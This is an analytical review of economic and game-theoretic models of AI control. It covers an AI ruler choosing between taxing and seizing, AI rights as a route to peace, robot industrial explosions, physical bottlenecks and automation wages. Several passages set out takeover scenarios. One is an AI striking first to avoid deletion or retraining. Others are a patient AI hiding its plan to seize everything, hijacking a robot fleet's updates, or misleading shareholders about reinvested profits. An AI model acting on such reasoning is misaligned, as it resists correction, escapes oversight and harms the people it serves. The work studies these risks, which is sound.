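With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 40, the condition is 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.67. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing is worth 190. If δ is 0.5, seizing is worth 110 and taxing is worth 80.

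Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But to limit what it takes, it must also expect to stay in power. If a newer AI had a 40 percent chance of displacing it in each period, then even if it valued the future as highly as the present, it should act as though its discount factor δ were 0.6 and would seize everything.

Thompson also warns against making AIs short-sighted to stop them from resisting shutdown, because a powerful AI with no interest in the future has no reason to leave people anything. Preventing resistance to shutdown can therefore conflict sharply with giving the AI a reason to limit what it takes. Nayebi's guarantee of obedience over repeated rounds required a discount factor below 1/9, while the AI in this example would need one six times as high before it chose to tax.

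### A ruler with robots

Thompson assumes that people stop producing after a seizure, so the AI's income from then on, *s*, is always less than *T*. A variation that is not in his paper drops that assumption. Suppose the AI has robots that can work the seized mines and bring in 50 per period, while *S* and *T* stay the same. The condition for taxing becomes 50δ ≥ 60, so δ would have to be at least 1.2. Since δ is always below 1, the AI always seizes everything.

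| AI's income per period after a seizure | Lowest δ at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 | none (would need 1) |
| 50 | none (would need 1.2) |

The robots only have to produce more than the AI could collect in tax, even if that is less than people produced. If people produce 80 per period and the AI takes half, robots that produce slightly more than 40 would be enough.

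Thompson could fairly reply that robots have other uses. If the robots could have earned 20 per period elsewhere, the AI gains only 30 by moving them to the mines, and it still taxes if δ is at least 0.86. He similarly argues that the AI might have better uses for its own effort than digging zinc, even if it dug faster than people. This principle, comparative advantage, helps people only while the AI's capacity is scarce. An AI whose robots could build more robots might have enough for both the mines and the other uses.

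Even if the robots did not exist at the start, a patient AI could tax people for decades while it built them, then seize everything once they were ready. Until then, people could not tell from its behaviour that the arrangement was temporary.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. With robots, the same outcome occurs however patient the AI is. Being able to leave also helps people less, because an AI that can run the mines without them loses little when they go. His conclusion therefore holds only if the AI depends on what people produce. Whether robots could end that dependence is a technological question outside the scope of his model.

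In Thompson's fourth and bleakest situation, the AI encounters people only once, so it has no future income from them to protect. His solution comes from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. An AI that wants more must pay in advance for zinc they have not yet produced. In an example where trading would bring the AI 40 and ignoring people would bring it 30, it pays if it values later delivery at 75 percent or more of immediate delivery. Otherwise it ignores them, and they remain at subsistence.

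An AI that wanted zinc nobody had produced yet could steal the mine, and if it had its own mining robots, it would not need to pay in advance. The model also leaves out forced labor. Thompson argues separately that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time. By the same reasoning, it would neglect anyone whose upkeep took more resources than they produced.

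He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay with, since by assumption it needs nothing from them.

Of these situations, only the one with effective punishment gives people control. Being able to leave or withhold production gives them some bargaining power. Under a single ruler, they have no moves in the game and are, in Thompson's words, "at the whim of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He suggests the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, as some human rulers did to encourage investment. But nobody could enforce the cap, so the AI could lift it whenever it would benefit from doing so.

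### Trading with AI instead of owning it

Salib and Goldstein expect more from the law because they assume a weaker AI. Its abilities are roughly human, though they could be well above or below that level, so it might win a war against humanity but could also lose one. At present it would be its developer's property. The developer could delete or retrain it as soon as a better-behaved model was available, and the police and courts would side with the developer. An AI with goals of its own would therefore have reason to attack first, and people who understood this would have reason to attack before it did.

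They represent this as a game with the following payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People could attack the AI by shutting it down or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking back yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have received 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

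Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects the worst. A law against deleting AIs might not help either, because people would still want to make a protected AI work for them. To keep it from rebelling, they would have to leave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and they would want more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, which is enough for both. If it were worth only 3,999, the total would be too small and no such law could keep the peace.

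The two sides cannot rely on an agreement not to fight, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead want to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Each trade brings each side only 3, but they can keep trading, while they can fight a decisive war only once. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by a successful attack.

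Salib and Goldstein think other rights would make people less safe. They would not let AIs improve or copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because an AI could use these freedoms to become much stronger before people could respond. AIs would also have duties, such as reporting what they use their computing power for, and courts could fine them or bar them from certain markets. Salib and Goldstein argue that such penalties can work only once AIs have something to lose.

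There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in either study could replace the other with machines.

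### How long the trading would last

The figure of 1,667 trades is calculated without discounting future gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the trader is very patient. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 - δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This total exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, trading forever is worth 300. More frequent trading makes the requirement easier to meet. If the two sides trade every day, 0.9994 per trade is about 0.80 per year, and a patient AI could well have a discount factor that high.

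A more serious problem is that the model makes attackers forfeit everything they have earned from trade. An attacker ends up with 5,000, no matter how many trades came before the attack. In the paper's appendix, which uses smaller numbers, three rounds of trade worth 4 each yield 12, more than the 10 from an attack. But an AI that traded for two rounds, kept the 8 it had earned and then attacked would finish with 18.

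An AI that keeps its earnings will weigh an attack only against the value of future trade, because it keeps the gains from past trade either way. If both sides can foresee when the remaining trade will be worth less than an attack, each will want to attack just before the other does. Each can anticipate this and plan to attack earlier still, and this reasoning, repeated back to the start, could prevent any peace. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds, so it depends on neither side knowing in advance when trade will stop being worthwhile.

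A superintelligence might stop trading with people when they had nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think AIs could go on hiring people long after becoming better at every job, as long as the AIs were short of something people do not need, such as advanced chips. They accept that AIs short of energy would benefit from taking over the world's power supply and letting people starve.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would have a reason not to seize human property even if people no longer worked and lived entirely off their investments. Seizing it would weaken property rights in general and so threaten the AIs' own wealth. An account of the Portuguese Inquisition quoted by Salib and Goldstein partly supports him. The Inquisition took all the assets of its victims, many of them rich merchants of Jewish descent. The damage spread, as Assadi would expect,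 and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, but the king and the nobility could do little to stop it. AIs might also learn to treat human property as a separate case, so that seizing it would not threaten their own.

Peace could fail even if trade is worth more than war, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. The more future trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If it is worth 6,000, each side should keep the peace only if it puts the chance of the other attacking below 50 percent. If it is worth 5,100, the limit is 9 percent, and if it is worth 15,000, the limit is 91 percent. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AIs rights early, while they are still weak. People would then be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would be good evidence that they meant to cooperate.

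Rights could also make the AIs more dangerous. An AI might save its earnings and spend them on chips, robots and political influence until the threat of war no longer deterred it. A reader of *Beyond Control*, a post in favour of the proposal, objected that AIs with rights would outgrow humanity economically and could then ignore it. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously. Besides the duties on AIs, they suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked.

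They argue that giving the AI rights can at worst delay a war, because an AI of this strength would attack anyway without them. But they acknowledge that a later war against a stronger AI could be much worse. Their argument also assumes that nothing else would have prevented the war. If engineers could build an equally capable AI that reliably accepted being switched off, giving it rights would surrender control that people could have kept.

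### Whether people could still change the rules

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects to AI rights for this reason. In an interview quoted in *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, he said that granting them "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". The post replies that human rights law routinely balances different groups' rights without making any group give up all of its own. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would override AI rights after a violent attack. But an off switch is most useful before an attack, when the evidence is still uncertain, and people would be more hesitant to use it on an AI that could sue anyone who deliberately destroyed it.

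In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan (2026) proposes keeping AIs as property and requiring every autonomous AI to have an owner. This would usually be its creator, if traceable. Otherwise, the AI could go to whoever first gained access and took custody, and the government could pay bounties to encourage people to look for such AIs. He gives the example of an automated newsletter that keeps publishing and taking payments after all record of its owners is lost. His rules would make someone responsible for its taxes and any harm it caused. They offer less help with an AI that can resist its owner, which is the kind Salib and Goldstein are concerned with.

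Under Salib and Goldstein's scheme, human legislatures would still write the law and could change it, but if they changed it too much, the AI would prefer war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80 percent. Each side would therefore expect 40 percent from fighting and would do better under any peace that gave it more.

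If the AI became strong enough to win a war nine times out of ten, it would expect 72 percent from fighting, and people would expect 8 percent. People would still do better to accept a peace that left them with 9 percent. They could bargain for up to 28 percent, but if they passed a tax that took more, they would probably start a war and lose it.

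## Whether machines could do without human labour

As long as AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, people can stop a hostile system by refusing to work, provided enough of them refuse and they can manage without the services it supplied. They lose this power once machines can do the same jobs. The AI then also has less reason to leave them any of what they own, as the robot variation on Thompson's model showed.

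Governments with obedient machines would also need their citizens less as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares a fully automated state to one that lives off oil revenue and can therefore ignore its people.

People can keep some of this power while doing very little of the work. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. The remaining task would hardly slow growth, but it could matter a lot for control. An economy that still needs people to replace its transformers will break down if they refuse. But if the job takes only a few hundred specialists, only they hold the power, and an AI could bribe or threaten them.

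### From directed workers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how machines' dependence on human labour might end through a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect this industrial explosion to start after AI has taken over mental work, because data on office tasks is plentiful and data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

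At first, AI would direct human workers. A builder might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the work and advise on each step, while other systems reorganised the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better direction would roughly double each worker's output, that better-run organisations would triple it again, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these would multiply total output by 12, which they round to about ten. Workers could still refuse at this stage, but those who see only their next instruction may not know what they are helping to build.

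Robots would then replace the workers. It would be enough for a network of mines, foundries, chip plants and assembly lines to make all its own parts, without any single robot copying itself. Davidson and Hadshar also describe a later stage of nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the atomic scale, but people would have lost the power to refuse before then.

How quickly this happens depends on the doubling time, the time a stock takes to become twice as large. A stock of one million robots that doubles every year reaches 1.024 billion after ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 2^10, or 1,024.

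| Doubling time | Time for one million robots to pass one billion |
|---|---|
| 6 years | about 60 years |
| 2 years | about 20 years |
| 1 year | about 10 years |
| 6 months | about 5 years |

The world's stock of robots last doubled in about six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. They think self-replicating robots could start with a doubling time of about one year. One of their two ways of reaching this figure starts from US manufacturing, which each year adds value worth about half of its buildings and machines. If it made only more buildings and machines, those would double in about two years. If AI directed the work, this might fall to one year or less.

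Their other estimate assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 a year each, because it works day and night and is more productive than average. It pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the new robots would need new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the salaried staff whose work makes up part of a robot's price. They admit these figures are rough, and elsewhere in the same note they expect the first doublings to take a few years.

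They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, a million robots become a billion in about 5.4 years, instead of the ten it would take with a constant doubling time of one year. They suggest the stock might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Animals with brains can multiply that fast, but they don't need manufactured semiconductors, as robots do.

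Binder used better data, from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. He calculated that if AI could do all human work and technology did not otherwise change, the economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are useless without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which lets producers change their methods, his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

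These are maximum rates for an economy that already has its robots. If growth starts from today's factories, Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the result depends on AI that can do all human work, including physical work, and the tables contain no evidence about when anyone will build it.

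### The robots of 2026

The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. If the number of robots at work kept growing by 9 percent a year, it would double about every eight years and reach a billion in roughly 60 years.

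Humanoid robots may be better suited to replacing people, because they can use buildings and tools designed for human bodies. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) in 2025, and that most current uses were specialised and often required a person to operate the robot remotely. Most buyers were companies and institutions that wanted the robots to help develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), so many of these machines were closer to research equipment than to replacement workers.

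Sales are rising quickly. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a total for the first half of 2026 that is three times IFR's figure for all of 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of robot.

Prices are falling too. Davidson and Hadshar put the cost of producing a humanoid at between $30,000 and $150,000 in 2025. By August 2026, according to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized model for around $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. At a tenth of a person's speed, it would take more than a year, and it would never pay for itself if someone on the same wage had to steer it.

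Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder thinks they mainly lack competent control, because people have used remotely operated machines for decades to handle radioactive material, build structures under the sea and perform surgery. If a surgeon can operate through a robot's arms, an AI with the surgeon's skill could too.

This is a strong argument about what robots can do, but human technicians kept those machines running. A self-sufficient economy has to do its own repairs. Suppose that every ten hours of robot activity, including repair work, cause wear that takes two hours to repair. The fleet then spends a fifth of its time on repairs. If the wear takes ten hours to repair, the fleet can do nothing but repair itself, and if it takes longer, the fleet gradually breaks down. Sales figures and demonstrations with engineers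 standing by don't show how close today's robots are to that limit.

### Physical bottlenecks as a means of control

Mueller argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that greater intelligence does not bring unlimited physical power, because machines still face physical and economic constraints. An AI may design a better turbine in an afternoon, but the turbine can't generate electricity until someone casts the blades, and the AI's owner may have to outbid other customers for time at the foundry.

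A machine subject to such constraints could not be all-powerful, but it might still be self-sufficient. Binder's calculation already includes many of them. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in his tables, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and without any fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Davidson and Hadshar concede that growth could also stall if some essential kind of machinery did not become cheaper with experience.

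Who holds the bottlenecks matters more for control. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that these bottlenecks are the best place to restrain AI. Luuk analyses catastrophes that would unfold within minutes to a couple of weeks, and argues that a superintelligent system could cause one only if it already had the necessary knowledge or could get it quickly, could quickly use that knowledge to gain control of something dangerous, and then misused that control. If the missing knowledge is physical, the experiments needed to get it usually take too long.

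He models discovery as a search in which an agent picks a hypothesis and tests it. The agent picks the most productive hypothesis available with probability β, a measure of intelligence between 0 and 1, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, a test succeeds with probability β + (1 - β)*r*.

Suppose *r* is 0.1 and each test takes 100 days. An agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19 percent of its tests and waits about 526 days on average for a success. An agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91 percent and waits about 110 days. Even an agent with perfect judgement would wait 100 days.

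In Luuk's simulations, a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. An agent with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk then required authorisation for 10 of the 100 possible discoveries. In the digital setting, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one without this requirement and 2.8 times as fast with it. Waiting for permission slows the more intelligent agent proportionately more because it wastes little time on bad hypotheses.

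Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems can do and what they can find out, rather than how intelligent they are. His bottlenecks do little to limit purely digital work, so he also favours designs that "put physics in the loop". For example, if a laboratory's ordering system released a dangerous chemical only after a person had turned a key, an AI would have to wait for that person however quickly it reasoned.

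The simulations' conclusion follows partly from their assumptions that the agent runs one test at a time and that intelligence cannot shorten a test. A thousand robot laboratories could run a thousand 100-day trials at once, and a better experimenter might learn more from each. But extra laboratories help less when each trial depends on the result of the last, since ten 100-day trials in sequence still take 1,000 days.

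A more serious difficulty is that Binder's industrial explosion uses the production methods of 2017, so it needs no new discoveries and slow experiments would not hold it back. It would be held back by a lack of land, ore, grid connections or chips, which people can refuse to supply for as long as they control them. Advanced chips may be the best of these to withhold. A reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggested that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the hardest part of the expansion, but doubted that this would prevent fast growth.

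A government could also reserve a vital step for people, for example by requiring every new robot to contain a control chip that only a human-run plant can make. If Binder is right about the last task in 20, this would slow growth only slightly at first. The rule would fail if machines learned to make the chip themselves, or if another country allowed robots without it.

Physical bottlenecks also protect people much less once the robots exist. One route to catastrophe that Luuk describes starts with dangerous equipment that is already in place, with little more than authorisation checks to prevent its misuse. A billion working robots would be equipment of this kind. Building them might take ten years, but an AI that broke into their software update system might take command of them within minutes. Limits on who can command the fleet, and the means of cutting its power, would have to be in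 place before the fleet was large enough to be dangerous.

### Whether self-maintaining machines would become harmful

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry, argues that people could not keep a self-sufficient machine economy safe even if its first machines were friendly. The argument is about what happens to the machines' surroundings over a long time, and it has four premises:

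1. Machines and people need different conditions. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, chips run best when very cold, and machinery lasts longer with little oxygen or water. People cannot live in such conditions.
2. Once machinery makes and repairs itself, its parts will vary, and the variants whose effects help them last or multiply will become more common. Dinosaurs did not plan to fly, but selection still turned their hair-like filaments into feathers.
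3. A self-sufficient machine economy does not need people to survive, so nothing selects for machines that follow human instructions or avoid harming people.
4. Designers and control systems can correct only some of the machinery's effects on the world, and harmful effects will accumulate faster than they can correct them.

Ellen concludes that the Earth would drift towards conditions that suit machines and kill people. No machine has to intend this, and it could happen much faster than human evolution.

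One critic valued the ecological picture but denied that it shows control to be logically impossible. The critic argued that machines could leave Earth for the rest of the solar system, or settle into the kind of symbiosis that evolution has produced. Designers could also give machines the kind of restraint that evolution gave children, who can learn to use a toilet. The critic's best example was India, where most Hindus have long refused to eat cattle although they easily could. A more intelligent species can evidently forgo an advantage for many generations, and a superhuman machine might do so for longer. The critic thought Ellen had shown, at most, that control is unachievable in practice.

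Ellen answered that some machines would always stay on Earth, just as an invasive species in Australia does not decide to move to another island. Unlike children, who depend on the adults who teach them and can do only local damage, self-sufficient machines would depend on nobody and could affect the whole planet. Ellen dismissed the cattle example, arguing that human customs are weak evidence about machinery that learns and reproduces. Another reader suggested that the custom has an economic explanation, since it lets landless families keep a cow that grazes on other people's land. Ellen added that if control cannot be achieved in practice, that is reason enough to restrict AI development.

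The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the hardest to establish. Selection works only on differences that pass from one generation to the next. A rusty robot does not pass on its rust, and if factories build from stored designs and check every copy against the original, accidental changes will rarely spread. But machines that redesign their successors introduce changes deliberately, and later generations inherit them.

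Suppose one such change makes factories pollute the air slightly and lets them multiply 10 percent faster than clean factories in each generation. If inspectors close 5 percent of the polluting factories per generation, the ratio of polluting to clean factories still grows, since 1.10 × 0.95 is 1.045. If they close 10 percent, the ratio shrinks, since 1.10 × 0.90 is 0.99. Correction can therefore keep up if the inspectors are good enough, and the first three premises do not rule that out. But if nobody recognises the pollution as harmful, polluting factories that start as one in a million will outnumber clean ones after about 145 generations.

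Ellen's conclusion is therefore a prediction about how many harmful changes would go unnoticed, and for how long. The third premise is a good reason to take it seriously. As long as factories need workers, a factory that poisons the town around it will eventually run out of them. A factory run by robots could keep operating unless an inspector with the power to close it did so.

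## What the economics of automation assumes about control

Economists study automation mostly to learn how it affects wages and growth. Their models can describe an economy in which machines do all the work, but nearly all the models assume that the machines do what their owners want. Some, but not all, of their conclusions hold without that assumption.

### Wages when machines can do every task

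The standard approach treats work as a set of tasks. A bakery has to mix dough, watch ovens, deliver bread and settle complaints, and it gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When a machine takes over the mixing, bakers lose that work. But bread gets cheaper, the bakery sells more of it, and it needs more people for the other tasks. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

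*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens to wages as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as the ability to perform every task people can. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and assumes that doing more of one task is of little use without doing more of the others. While enough tasks still need people, labour is scarce and well paid. Once very few tasks do, workers also have to take tasks that machines can perform, and they are paid no more than a machine would cost for the same work.

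One of their illustrations has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour. If the wage with no automation is 1, their formulas give these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

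Automation first raises wages almost sevenfold. Then, as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 82 to 91 percent, wages fall by about 85 percent. That returns them to where they started, even though the economy now produces 11 times as much. Until shortly before the fall, workers who judged automation by its effect so far would expect it to keep making them richer.

More machinery keeps labour scarce for longer, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In a simulation where machines can do every task after 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves some tasks to people indefinitely. Wages again collapse, but they start to recover around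 the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

Wages can rise forever if enough hard tasks remain and machines take them over slowly. But wages eventually stop rising if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such resources earn a tenth of all income, wages in their model peaked after about ten years, even though some tasks always remained for people.

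Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy in which computing power keeps growing and can do any work, including physical work by controlling machinery. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, food, logistics and science as examples. Other work, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and live performance, is supplementary. He proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

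In this economy, a worker can earn at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That limit levels off while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. If machines needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. After ten more doublings, labour could earn at most about 0.1 percent of income.

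Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they did before AGI. In a competitive economy, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must already earn at least that much outside the zone. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if workers in the zone also need land or energy, because the AI economy might outbid them for it.

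This is consistent with the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe, because Restrepo compares wages under AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power. In the table, too, the final wage is no lower than the wage with no automation. Today's workers already earn more than they would with no automation, so they could lose a great deal without falling below that level.

### Why finding work may not be enough

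Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking that people will always find work. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 20 contracts or 10 meals, and a person can produce one contract or two meals. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal, it could write two contracts, while the person could write only half of one. The economy therefore gets more of both if the person cooks and the machine writes contracts.

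Even if the principle holds, the job may not pay enough to live on. If machine time costs $10 an hour and a machine can cook in 12 minutes the two meals a person cooks in an hour, the machine does the person's work for $2, so no employer will pay the person more than $2 an hour. A 40-hour week then brings in at most $80. If necessities cost $120 a week, the other $40 has to come from savings, relatives or the state.

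In Restrepo's model, wages do not fall to zero because machine time stays expensive as long as it has other valuable uses. But nothing in the model keeps wages above subsistence, and machines that compete with people for land and energy could also raise the cost of living.

Comparative advantage doesn't reserve essential work for people either. If only people cooked and only machines wrote contracts, doubling the number of machines would double the number of contracts but add no meals. As machines multiplied, another contract would eventually be worth so little compared with another meal that some machines would switch to cooking. Restrepo uses this reasoning to explain why machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, even if people continue to do some of it alongside them.

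### Machines as property

People in these models can do well even when their wages collapse, because they own the machines. Korinek and Suh assume a typical household that supplies labour and owns all the capital, so its profits more than make up for its lost wages. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power, and suggests sharing it through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource.

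Both models treat AI as capital that serves its owner, like an oven. Suppose an automated economy produces $1,000, of which $50 goes to workers and $950 to the owners of machines. If people own the machines, they can divide the whole $1,000 among themselves. If the machines decide how to use the $950, people have at most $50. The production equations are the same in both cases, and they do not show who decides what the factories make next.

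Legal ownership of the machines would not guarantee people control over them, because ownership is a claim on other people's behaviour and depends on courts, banks and police to enforce it. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include decision-making, national security and policing. Under his theorem, machines do all bottleneck work, so the owners would rely on machines to enforce their rights over machines.

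An owner could also lose control without anyone breaking the law. For example, a mining company run entirely by AI might report every year that it has to reinvest all its profits in new robots, and its shareholders might be unable to judge whether this is true. They would become enormously rich on paper, but the AI would decide how to use every tonne of ore. Shareholders already have a milder version of this problem with human managers, whom they can at least replace with other people.

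Property might still protect people if AI systems had reasons of their own to respect it, as Assadi argues. It would also protect them if the machines that enforced the law were reliably obedient, but then the control problem would already be solved. Either way, people who owned little would depend on taxes and transfers while also losing political influence.

### Putting a price on extinction

Some economists assign a probability to the failure of control instead of assuming that AI serves its owners. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should keep using an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year of use but carries a risk of killing everyone.

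The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones values one at about $250,000 in the United States, where consumption is about $40,000 a person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* the growth rate and *v* the value of a year of life measured in this way, people should continue only while

δ × *v* < *g*

If the risk is 1 percent, the left side is 0.01 × 6, or 6 percent, which is less than the 10 percent gain. If the risk is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent, which is more than the gain, so people should never start.

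As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them. With the 1 percent risk, they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

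In another version of the model, people face the whole risk once, when they first switch the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. These are the largest risks of extinction that Jones finds worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
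| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is above 1, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as consumption grows, so infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because Jones treats an individual's risk of death and humanity's risk of extinction as the same kind of loss. If AI can halve the death rate, accepting some chance of extinction may give everyone now alive a longer expected life.

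That step is the most disputable in the paper. It equates a 10 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although, as Jones acknowledges, many people think extinction is far worse. He also says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, and he leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. His model counts any future in which people survive and prosper as a success, even if they no longer have any control over the machines.

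### Growth after a takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include the loss of control in their model. They define a takeover as AI making the most important decisions with no possibility of human interference. In their view, the fastest growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would delay everything else in a fully automated economy. They assume growth of 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and, in their main example, 30 percent with one.

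They reach a catastrophe through four uncertain steps. AI that can do all valuable work has to arrive (probability *p*₁) and take over (*p*₂). It then either has the wrong goals from the start (*p*₃) or has good goals at first but cannot correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄). The probability of catastrophe is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 - *p*₃)*p*₄

If each step has a probability of one half, this comes to 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. The second part covers an AI that treats people well for decades and then fails them. For example, it might keep maximising consumption after pollution from its factories has become deadly, or it might stop working and leave people with machinery they cannot run or repair.

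Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept. In their main example, with risk aversion of 1.5, the planner should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but comes later, it must be at least 196 years away. The limit on immediate risk is 45 percent at a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001 percent at 2.

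The very low limits depend heavily on how they measure present living standards. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Using Jones's figure in the same formula raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

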